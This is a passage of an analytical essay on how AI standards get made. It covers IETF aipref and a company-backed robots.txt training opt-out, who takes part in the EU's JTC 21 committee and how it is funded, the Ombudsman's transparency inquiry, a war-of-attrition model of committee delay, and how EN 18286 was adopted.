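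Chairs also have less visible ways to influence a group. They publish the agenda for each session, with the time for each item, and so decide what gets discussed while people are still alert. In the IETF, a prospective chair also helps write the charter. The group's history lists Nottingham as editor while the charter was in preparation and as chair from the day of its approval. This is normal, and there is no sign that he abused the position. But the choice of chair affects the scope as well as the meetings, so a sponsor worried about one company's influence should settle on the chair before anyone negotiates the charter. In ISO and IEC, the committee's secretariat has some of the same influence, since it circulates the drafts and writes observations on the comments.

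Narrowing the scope is harder to recognise as capture because it often looks like good management. Cooper argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, and Digiday reports that inference has become central to most recent licensing deals between publishers and technology companies. If a standard covered only training, AI companies would face no common signal about inference, the use that publishers now most want to sell.

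But others besides AI companies wanted a smaller scope. According to the summary of the November 2025 sessions, several speakers objected to a catch-all category for "automated processing" because it might let a website refuse screen readers, captioning and other tools that disabled people rely on. The chairs dropped the category after participants in those sessions failed to agree. Someone looking only at the result could easily have mistaken this for a victory by AI companies, so observers need minutes that record who argued for what, and why.

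Finally, participants can forum shop, which normally means taking a proposal to whichever standards body is most likely to approve it. They can also threaten to leave, and a body that wants to keep the work may then lower its demands. Four large companies recently went further and announced that they would use a design before any standards body had approved it.

### The companies that didn't wait

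On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft titled *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* to the IETF. It describes a few ordinary lines of robots.txt that a site could use to tell every participating company whether it may train on the site's content. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced they would support it, and Anthropic began work on its own version. The draft has no formal standing. Anyone can submit one, and according to Cooper more than 1,000 arrive each year. But she argues that if enough websites add the lines, the design may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

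Springer called this the "antithesis" of how the IETF works, because the companies had announced support for a draft that nobody had reviewed. The companies can reply that the design builds on the group's own work. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that it uses the group's definition of AI training, and that Kelley plans to propose it as a change to the group's attachment draft, which the group had set aside to make progress on the vocabulary. Many existing crawlers could read the new lines with little change. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google says that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for a simpler control.

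Both sides have a point, but the order of events favours Springer's side. A group can easily reject a draft before anyone uses it. Once thousands of websites have added the lines, the group can only adopt the design or ask all of them to change their files again. The companies have also chosen which part of the agenda gets deployed first. Their design covers training but not search, though Google and Microsoft account for almost the whole web search market. As Cooper points out, they could have used the group's provisional definition to cover search.

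The early start has also produced some of the inconsistency that a standard is supposed to prevent, because the same few lines will do different things at Google and Microsoft. If a site uses the shared line and doesn't separately set Google's own control, Google will also exclude it from "grounding" in the Gemini app, where the model draws on web pages to answer a question. Microsoft will keep training and grounding as separate settings.

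A charter binds the group, not its participants, so no clause could have stopped any of this. But two years of missed deadlines made it easier, because the companies could present themselves as delivering something useful while the discussion continued, and publishers had no finished alternative to point to.

The choice may also matter legally. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow websites' machine-readable preferences. Google describes Kelley's design as consistent with that code. If regulators come to accept the design as the usual signal, what publishers can refuse could depend on a design that no standards body has approved.

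### Taking the first draft or the chair away from industry

One remedy is for a public agency to write the first draft, collect comments from anyone, and then hand the text to a standards body. This would remove the advantage of the company that can spare an engineer for three months. But the agency's draft would be just as hard to replace as a company's, so the agency's own preferences would matter more. Large companies may also dominate the comments, as they did in the EU agencies' open consultations. The standards body can also rewrite the text in meetings that the same companies attend.

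A neutral first draft might not have helped aipref, which already had a first draft from outside the big AI companies. The group got stuck because its participants wanted different things, and a better text would not have changed that.

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consulting firm, would move the chair instead. Their proposal and reasons appear in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They argue that the European system works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety, but badly when a standard affects fundamental rights, because well-resourced companies can shape the text in private and few of the people affected can take part.

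They therefore want two tracks. The standards bodies would keep the first kind of work, and the European Commission would preside over the second, where the interests of the people affected conflict with the provider's or where protecting them is politically contested. The Commission would itself issue the resulting technical rules, called "common specifications". Yeung wanted the Commission to start with the AI Act because JTC 21 was going to miss its August 2025 deadline for the Act's standards.

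The proposal rightly admits that some technical choices are political. Engineers cannot decide from their own expertise how many errors a hiring system may make, and for which applicants. But somebody has to sort the projects, and Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria. Aipref would be hard to place because a shared signal in robots.txt is clearly a matter of making products work together, but the dispute over what it should cover is a conflict between AI companies and the people whose work they use.

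The Commission's own record is another reason for doubt. In 2007 businesses sat on far more of its expert groups than consumer organisations did, so putting the Commission in charge would not by itself bring in the people Yeung and Shaw want to protect. The Commission would also be writing the detailed rules under a law it had proposed, which would make the two jobs less separate than they are now. The more open process Yeung asks for might also take longer than the one that had just missed its deadline. If the Commission does take the chair, it should first have to publish a charter for each specification, with a comment period on the scope and exclusions, because companies would otherwise try to influence those decisions in private.

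## Deciding who takes part

Once the sponsors have agreed on a charter, they have to decide who may join the group. JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, is a good case because it combines several admission rules. People have also argued since January 2025 over whom its members represent, which outsiders cannot check.

### Rules for letting people in

JTC 21 works mainly through national delegations. Someone who wants to influence a country's position applies to its national standards body, which runs a "mirror committee" on the same subject as the European one. According to the European Commission, the national body must build a consensus in that committee and present it to the European committee as a single position. National bodies also cast the votes.

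Under this rule a small firm can make its case in its own country, and a company cannot gain votes simply by sending more people to European meetings. But minority views can be lost when each country settles on a single position. If consumer groups lose the same argument in twelve countries, the European committee may receive twelve national positions, none of which includes their objection.

The rule also depends on each country seeking out people who would not come forward on their own initiative. The European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) includes a survey of member states with 14 respondents. Eight had no office or contact person to deal with small firms, academics or groups such as consumers and trade unions about joining national standards work. Fourteen responses are too few to describe the whole EU, but they make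 it risky to assume that the national route works everywhere.

EU law gives four European organisations another way to take part. ANEC represents consumers, ECOS environmental groups, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) workers, and Small Business Standards (SBS) small firms. According to CEN's report for 2025, they attend its committees as observers and take part in the working groups that write the drafts. They have no vote, but they can submit a formal opinion when a draft goes out for comment or to a vote. The committee undertakes to consider the opinion and reply, but it can go ahead regardless. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable.

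A standards body can also sell membership. The fees pay for staff and meetings, and members who have paid have a reason to turn up. But a charity may be unable to afford a fee that a large company barely notices. If each membership carries a vote, the rules have to stop a company from joining several times through its subsidiaries.

At the IETF, anyone can take part as an individual, without paying a membership fee or being nominated. Open participation works less well in groups that decide by vote, because a company can ask its business partners to join just before an important vote. A group can prevent this by giving votes only to people who have attended a certain number of earlier meetings, but that also takes votes away from people who could not afford to attend. The IETF avoids the problem by not counting votes, although this gives its chairs more discretion.

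Under another rule, the sponsor appoints the experts. The European Commission does this for its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement may suit an advisory group, but the Commission argues that it would bar AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of technical knowledge it needs.

Finally, a body can sort applicants into interest categories, then reserve seats for some categories or limit the seats of others. This rule deals with balance directly, whereas the others leave it to chance or somebody's judgement. It only works if the body sorts people correctly. A consultant who helps banks comply with the AI Act could count as industry, as a professional or, if self-employed, as independent. If such consultants can choose their own category, a limit on industry seats will have little effect.

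### The cost of taking part

An organisation admitted to a working group still has to do the work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in September that JTC 21's draft on risk management had attracted more than 1,300 comments, and its draft on quality management more than 1,100. At five minutes each, the risk-management comments alone would take about 108 hours to discuss. A consumer group with one expert has to choose which discussions to attend.

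The work also takes skill in writing precise requirements, which few people learn anywhere else. A charity may believe that staff should be able to overrule an AI system that rejects benefit claims. To get this into a standard, somebody has to specify who may overrule the system, how quickly, and what record the system must keep. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. An objection that is right in principle may fail because nobody has turned it into a requirement of this kind.

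Training helps a little. ANEC set up a task force in February 2025 to prepare consumer professionals for the national mirror committees. According to ETUC, it had nine members from eight countries, or about one person per country in a committee that was working on all the main requirements for high-risk AI systems at once.

Travel is another expense. JTC 21 held four-day meetings in Stavanger in May 2025 and in Copenhagen that November. People could join the Stavanger meeting online, which saved the fare but still took four days. SC 42, the international committee whose texts JTC 21 often adopts, met in Delhi in April and in Sydney in October. The contributors to ETUC's newsletter have the job of telling civil society what the committees are doing. ETUC explained in November that none of them could attend the Sydney meeting in person, so they wrote their report from the meeting documents.

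Fees also affect who takes part, though they vary between national bodies. The Commission has proposed a new standardisation regulation that would require these bodies to reduce the cost of participation for small and medium-sized firms, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026).

Confidentiality makes taking part harder for small organisations. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part in the work. A large company can register its own specialists in security, statistics and law, but a charity with one registered expert cannot simply send the draft to an outside statistician to check a bias test.

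JTC 21 has tried to get around this. In April 2025 its task group on inclusiveness and the AI Standards Hub held an online workshop for invited civil society organisations, where the editors of the risk-management standard explained its structure. Anyone can also comment during the public enquiry on a draft, but by then the experts have usually settled most of their differences. The working group on quality management had agreed its text unanimously before the enquiry opened, so outsiders who objected had to ask it to change a text its members had already accepted.

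People who have already paid these costs may gain a further advantage when a project runs late. In October 2025 the board that oversees JTC 21 asked it to have small groups of "already active experts" finish six delayed drafts, which did not help people who had been unable to afford to take part.

### What EU grants pay for

The EU pays the four European organisations to take part in standards work. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives average yearly grants for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. CEN's report lists how many of its technical bodies (committees, working groups and similar) each organisation had access to in 2025. Dividing each organisation's grant by its number of bodies gives a rough idea of the funding available per body.

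| | Represents | EU grants per year | CEN technical bodies, 2025 | Grant per technical body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |

The last column is approximate. The grants and the committee counts cover different periods, SBS receives a different type of grant, and none of the four follows every body it may enter. The grants also have to cover policy work and publicity. Even so, the amounts are small. An expert who costs €300 a day and spends one day a week on a single committee would cost €13,500 over 45 weeks, about twice what ANEC or ETUC has for each technical body by this estimate.

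An organisation in this position has to concentrate on a few committees. ECOS has access to the most technical bodies and the least money for each, which may partly explain why it mostly just watches JTC 21. It may also think that other subjects matter more to the environment.

The Commission, citing an evaluation it published in June 2025, says that EU funding mostly covers these organisations' costs. It also says that they still struggle with long projects, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills. Both statements can be true, because an organisation that only takes on work it can pay for will find that its grants roughly cover its costs, however much work it has turned down.

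The European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund, paid for ANEC's AI task force. Consumer representation on a set of standards with legal effect therefore depends partly on a donor's continued interest.

With enough resources, one of these organisations can hold an important position. SBS provides the head of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the group's quality management standard has since become the first AI Act standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. But SBS represents businesses, and a small company that sells hiring software may want much the same rules as a large one, so SBS's position is weak evidence that consumers or workers have influence.

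SBS and ETUC also proposed the task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. An ETUC representative chairs it, with a co-chair from ANEC. It meets monthly, and a few people from industry and the Commission also attend. Its newsletter has about 500 subscribers and lists which drafts are coming up for comment and where civil society could contribute, so a small organisation can wait for the one draft it cares about instead of following them all. Organisations still have to find the time to write their comments, though, and the task group does not draft the standards itself.

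### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members in January 2025 and concluded that large technology companies had too many of the places. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an online summary of its report, gives figures for two groups, academia (23 people, or 16 percent of the sample) and civil society (13 people, or 9 percent). These percentages imply a sample of about 144 people.

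The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025. It asked JTC 21's experts about their nationality, their gender and the interest they represented, among other things. The Commission says that "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not say how many experts answered or what share each category made up.

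The two claims may be compatible. Academia and civil society together made up 25 percent of the campaign group's sample. If the committee's membership had the same proportions, public authorities and independents would have to make up just over another 25 percent for the Commission's claim to hold. Some of these members may be civil servants, since the Commission has encouraged national authorities to join. The rest would have to be independents, and nobody has published a definition of that category.

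Consultants are the most likely source of confusion. The Ombudsman asked the Commission how many members came from "private consultancies", as a separate category. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on this or any of the other categories. It instead cited a questionnaire result, which does not show which category consultants were counted in. Someone who works alone and advises AI companies could honestly tick "independent", but a campaign group that saw their client list would count them as having a business interest.

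How the task group classifies independent experts who earn their living from AI companies could easily decide which side has the majority. Suppose that 54 of every 100 experts fall into the Commission's four non-business categories, and that 10 of those 54 are such independents. Counting those 10 as business would reduce the non-business share from 54 to 44 percent.

The two counts may also cover different people. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries at the committee's May 2025 meeting, plus over 1,000 specialists in the national mirror committees. ETUC's newsletter puts attendance at over 160, so CADE's figure of more than 300 probably describes the whole committee. If so, and if the committee was about as large a few months earlier, the campaign group's sample covered roughly half of it. People whose employers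 are easy to identify may have been more likely to be included.

The questionnaire has a different weakness, because people chose whether to answer it. An expert from a trade union may have been keener to fill in a form about inclusiveness than an engineer sent to discuss logging. Without a response rate, readers cannot tell how much this matters.

ETUC said in its June 2025 newsletter that the survey's results would appear in a later edition. In September it said that JTC 21 had published them internally and promised a synthesis in the next edition, but the November edition contained none. The full results and the task group's proposals for making the committee more inclusive are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the people the proposals are meant to bring in cannot read them.

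The campaign group's count supports the claim that civil society had a small share of the members the group could identify. The Commission's count supports only the claim that a minority of those who answered described themselves as representing business. If the categories apply only to JTC 21's own experts, both counts leave out the members of the mirror committees, who shape the national votes. Neither count covers who wrote the drafts, so a committee with a non-business majority could still be working mostly from text that companies supplied.

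The Commission also doubts that industry's share should be low. It argues that industry has a central role because the work needs highly technical people and companies are the main users of harmonised standards. This is a good argument for including many engineers, but it is weaker on questions such as how much bias is acceptable, where the people who bear the consequences are not the ones using the standard.

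### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (date from the case record published with European Commission, 2026). In August the Commission replied that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

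The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, about how safe high-risk systems must be and how well they must protect fundamental rights. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of the members' affiliations. She also found it hard to reconcile the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for the process with court rulings that require it to monitor the standards bodies in detail.

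The Commission answered in February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it gave several reasons for keeping the minutes and affiliations closed.

One reason the Commission gave was that it did not have the information. CEN and CENELEC keep the documents on their own platform, which does not show the experts' employers. This is a fair answer about affiliations but a less convincing one about minutes, because the same reply says that five officials from the responsible unit can open JTC 21's folders. Lawyers may disagree about whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can read on another organisation's platform.

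Another ground was a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and that minutes and experts' contributions never become law. The Commission has now cited the quality management standard, so the first point no longer applies to it. The point about minutes and contributions may still hold, because the Court has not ruled on documents from the drafting process.

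The Commission also said that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. A leaked draft could plausibly reduce sales, but a list of the authors' employers seems much less likely to.

The Commission rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for its expert groups to JTC 21. It pointed out that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies. But a group can require its members to declare their interests and still let them take part. The campaign group had asked for consultants to name the clients they represent, and a rule limited to that would not have excluded any engineers.

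There is a better argument for some confidentiality, which the committee's code of conduct hints at with its rule against revealing who said what. An engineer may admit that her own company's product would fail a proposed test if she knows this won't appear in the press. That is a reason to leave names out of published minutes, but a committee can still publish a list of its members and their employers, or a summary of the arguments it considered.

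On 30 April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for explaining how it monitored the work and what it had done to make the process inclusive. She said transparency was still a problem and called a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

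On 27 November the European Ombudsman went further and asked the Commission to act on the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply. By then the inquiry had lasted 14 months, and the first of the standards already had legal effect.

### Recording whom members represent

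The Commission's request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups to take part effectively. The Commission could ask them to include the number of experts in each interest category, and then publish the figures. These totals would reveal no personal data or copyrighted text, so most of the objections to releasing minutes would not apply.

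In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and would add requirements on transparency and accountability. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree. In the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two other business organisations welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized firms.

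The proposal is also meant to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. A shorter project costs a small organisation less in total. But if the committee fits the same work into fewer months by meeting more often, an organisation with one expert will miss more meetings.

The sponsors of a new group can avoid much of the JTC 21 dispute by asking on the application form who employs the applicant, who is paying for their time on the project and, for consultants, which kinds of client provide most of their income. Someone other than the applicant should then assign the interest category, using published definitions. The group should publish the total for each category and record which category each draft and each accepted comment came from.

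Reserved seats need a budget as well. In the security-testing group described earlier, the sponsors would want people who defend hospital networks. A hospital that is short of such people will not lend one for a day a week just because the charter reserves a seat. If the sponsors pay for the person's time, the hospital can hire a replacement. The money should come from a common fund so that the defender does not depend on an AI developer in the same group.

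Sponsors should settle all this before the first meeting, while people are applying and have a reason to answer questions. JTC 21 sent out its questionnaire almost four years after the committee began.

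## Decision rules, drafting groups and speed

A working group needs a rule for deciding when a text is finished even though some members still object. A strict rule protects the minority but lets them delay the work. Loosening it speeds up the work, but members who are overruled may ignore the result. In October 2025 the boards that oversee JTC 21 loosened its rules partway through the work on the AI Act standards, and several of its project leaders protested.

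### Who can block a text

At the IETF, no participant has a veto. The chair decides whether an objection still needs an answer, so one person with a sound technical point can delay a draft longer than fifty people repeating a complaint the group has already dealt with. The finished text then goes to the steering group, where a single member can hold it up until the authors fix a problem, as Paul Wouters did with the aipref charter. A company that wants to stop a text has to persuade a few well-placed people, and sending more staff to the meetings won't help much.

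ISO and IEC also rely on a chair's judgement, but countries then vote. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If 30 countries vote yes or no, eight can defeat a draft that the other 22 support. No company can defeat a draft alone, though one with offices in many countries can lobby several national bodies at once.

CEN and CENELEC hold national votes too, but they give larger countries more weight, so a few large countries voting together can defeat a text that most members support. Losing the vote also matters more than at ISO, where a country can decline to adopt a standard it dislikes. According to the cover page of CEN's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026), CEN's members, who come from 34 countries including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, must adopt a European standard unaltered as a national one.

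Organisations such as ANEC and ETUC cannot block a European text. They can comment during the Enquiry, which is the public consultation and first national vote on a draft, and again during the Formal Vote on the final version (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 has 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts. If the committee skips the Formal Vote, these organisations lose one of their two chances to comment.

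The European Commission has no vote either, but it can refuse to cite a finished standard. It now intervenes much earlier. ETUC reported in December 2025 that, before the Enquiry began, the Commission would check every AI standard it had requested. The Commission had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found so many problems that the drafting team was rewriting it.

### Why committees take so long

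Economists often explain why committees are slow with a war of attrition model, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner used this model in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988) to compare committees with a market in which companies launch products and hope that others follow. They concluded that committees are slower but more likely to end with everyone using the same standard.

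In a simple version, two companies each want a committee to adopt their own design. The winner gets a benefit worth *a*, and the loser gets *b*, which is smaller but still better than having no standard. Neither gets anything until they agree, and both discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. If *r* is 0.1, a benefit loses about a tenth of its value for each year of delay.

At any moment a company can give in and receive *b*. If it holds out instead, the delay costs it *rb* per year, but it may gain the extra *a* − *b* if its rival gives in. A company that expected its rival to give in very soon would always wait, and one that expected its rival never to give in would stop at once. Both companies are willing to do either only if the cost of waiting equals the expected gain. If each gives in at a rate of λ per year, this means:

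λ(*a* − *b*) = *rb*, so λ = *rb*/(*a* − *b*)

Either company can end the dispute, so it ends at twice this rate. The expected delay is therefore:

1/(2λ) = (*a* − *b*)/(2*rb*)

Suppose *b* is 2 and *r* is 0.1. If *a* is 3, each company gives in at a rate of 0.2 per year, and the expected delay is 2.5 years. About one dispute in seven would last more than five years. If *a* is only 2.2, the expected delay falls to half a year. The delay depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, so two companies may fight for years even over a standard that would benefit them both.

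In this model, the delay cancels out any expected gain from holding out. With *a* at 3, each company's expected benefit after discounting is 2, the same as if it had given in on the first day. Tossing a coin at the first meeting would have given each an expected benefit of 2.5.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Each side knows what the other stands to gain, and those stakes never change. The companies cannot compromise, pay each other or launch a design on their own. Real committees often compromise, which should make them faster than the model predicts. The formula also describes only the case where both sides are equally stubborn. The model allows another outcome, in which everyone expects one company to give in, perhaps because its rival has never backed down before, and so it gives in immediately.

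But some participants may not want a standard at all. For them *b* is close to zero, and the expected delay grows without limit as *b* approaches zero. Some members of aipref may be in this position, since an AI company that can use web pages freely while no signal exists has little reason to hurry.

A sponsor can shorten a dispute by reducing what the winner gains over the loser. If competing designs rely on patents, for example, the companies can agree on licence terms before they choose a design. Starting before anyone has built a product also helps, because a company that would have to rebuild its product after losing will hold out longer.

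Delay can also help a group choose the better proposal. Farrell and Timothy Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, consider companies that know the quality of their own proposal but not of their rival's. A company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out for longer and tends to win. A coin toss would be quicker but would ignore quality. This defence of delay only works if companies hold out because their proposals are better. A company may also hold out because it has already shipped a product, or because it can afford to pay an engineer to attend meetings for another year and its opponent can't.

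*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) tests the link between commercial stakes and delay, using proposals made to the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet became a large business and the IETF slowed down. Simcoe estimated how commercial each working group was from the email addresses on its mailing list, since a company address suggests a business interest and a university address usually doesn't.

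Companies may be drawn to harder technical problems, which would take longer anyway. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's proposed standards with documents it published only for information or as experiments. Those documents go through much of the same process, but companies have less reason to fight over them because the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards. Greater commercial involvement went with longer delays for the standards but not for the other documents, and Simcoe linked the IETF's slowdown to conflict over who would benefit.

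This is good evidence, though not proof, that commercial conflict slows committees down. An email address is a rough guide to someone's interests, and a consultant may use a personal one. The comparison is also weaker if commercial groups put their hardest problems into standards and their easy ones into other documents. A longer delay doesn't show that the IETF made worse decisions, since the extra time may have improved the standards. The IETF also doesn't hold national votes, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a committee like JTC 21.

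### How JTC 21 fell behind

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023. The original deadline for adopting them was April 2025 according to the JTC 21 secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025) gives August 2025. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to put the standards into practice.

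The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the time needed to build consensus and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard. According to ETUC, the Commission told JTC 21's meeting in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Neither said that two sides were refusing to compromise over rival texts, though officials may prefer not to say so in public.

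Which remedy will work depends on the cause. If the problem is inexperience, a few experts who have written standards before should be able to finish a draft faster than a large group of beginners. If the members disagree about what companies should have to do, a small group can go faster only by leaving out some of those members.

The risk management standard may have suffered from both problems. Late in 2025, its working group was still completing its review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests". To save time, the group had also set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks and planned to return to them in 2026.

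### The October 2025 shortcut

First, on 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards postponed any new proposal for JTC 21 work that was not directly linked to the Commission's request, although they accepted that some met a market need. According to ETUC, work on the postponed proposals could not begin until the responsible working group had dealt with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards.

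Between 14 and 16 October the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. Working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard directly after a positive Enquiry, without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 would keep any comments from the Enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

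Leaders of several of the AI projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the normal process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that the leaders thought handing the drafts to selected experts breached the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standards work.

CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the decision was "exceptional" and meant to deliver the standards on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). They added in their own statement that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone.

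Small drafting groups are not unusual. The IETF uses design teams, but the full working group makes the final decision. The boards' wording gave JTC 21's working groups a chance to comment on the drafts but no clear right to reject them. The lack of a clear right to reject drafts was the project leaders' best argument, since people who had spent years on a draft could lose control of it to a few colleagues.

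Skipping the Formal Vote is easier to defend. According to CEN, technical changes at that stage can only correct errors and need the technical board's approval, while other technical comments have to wait for a later amendment or revision. So the Formal Vote mainly lets countries accept or reject the changes made since the Enquiry, and if there haven't been any, they would be voting on the same text twice.

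The two measures are harder to defend together. If a working group could only comment on a draft, its objections might be rejected, come up again in the Enquiry, and then have to wait for the next edition while companies followed the published text. National bodies could still vote no, and the shortcut gave them more reason to. Under the normal process, a country that wants one requirement changed can vote yes and expect the working group to consider its comment before the final vote. If the comment will wait for the next edition, voting no may be the only way to get the change in time. The shortcut could therefore have caused some drafts to fail and slowed the work.

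ETUC reported in November that JTC 21's chair had prepared an implementation plan with the heads of the working groups and the project leaders, and that the plan took the experts' concerns into account. ETUC gave no details, so it is unclear whether the working groups got back the right to reject a draft. The committee met in Copenhagen later that month and received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission supported the boards' decisions.

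### The route EN 18286 took

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, sets out how AI providers should organise their work to meet their duties under Article 17 of the AI Act, including how they test systems, manage data and report serious incidents. It was the first AI Act standard to be cited, but it seems to have used neither part of the shortcut, so its citation is probably not evidence that the shortcut worked.

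The working group agreed the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' three-day meeting began, so the small drafting group does not deserve the credit. CEN and CENELEC stated that the text's Enquiry would come in the next few weeks, while the drafting group had yet to finish the six delayed drafts.

It is harder to establish whether JTC 21 skipped the Formal Vote. The Enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and a revised text then went through formal approval, according to Lumenova AI (2025), a software company that has since updated its article. CEN's catalogue lists the standard at the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026, while Lumenova AI dates the approval to 12 July. The month between those dates doesn't show whether a vote took place, because CEN's procedure has a one-month wait after either a positive vote or a decision to skip the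 vote.

The text itself provides better evidence. In July 2026, three specialists at BSI, the British standards body, presented the standard. Their slides, *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), refer to an "FprEN" version, the label that CEN's *Formal Vote* uses for a final draft sent to that vote. The slides also cite clauses 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, whereas sections 8 and 9 of the Enquiry draft ended at 8.7 and 9.6. The scope had also changed to state that the standard was primarily for organisations supplying high-risk systems.

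Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would have kept the Enquiry comments for the next version. This text has new clauses, so it almost certainly took the normal route. The process still took exactly a year from the working group's agreement to 14 October 2026, when the standard took legal effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. The vote closed 20 weeks after the Enquiry ended. Skipping it would have saved five months at most, but the committee would have had to publish a text it already knew how to improve.

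EN 18286 may have moved quickly because its members had settled their differences before the Enquiry, which fits the war of attrition model. Its subject was also easier, because ISO already had well-known standards for quality management and AI management, and the Enquiry draft had annexes mapping its clauses to theirs. A working group that has to define an acceptable level of bias has no comparable standard to copy.

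### Where the other drafts stand

The other requested standards moved more slowly. The table compares the plans ETUC reported in December 2025 with the standards' status in July 2026, as given in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
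|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Start the Enquiry on 23 January 2026 | In development, now covering only logging |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Start the Enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Number now used for transparency |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Rewrite by Christmas, then resolve comments by the end of January | In development |
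| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft by early 2026 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Start the Enquiry by February 2026 | In development |

"In development" covers everything from a first draft to a final vote, and some of these drafts may have advanced since July. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the logging draft had reached its Enquiry by early June. The committee had planned to start that Enquiry in January. In July, EN 18286 was the only requested standard on the Luxembourg list that JTC 21 had published, and less than six months remained to meet the boards' target for the others.

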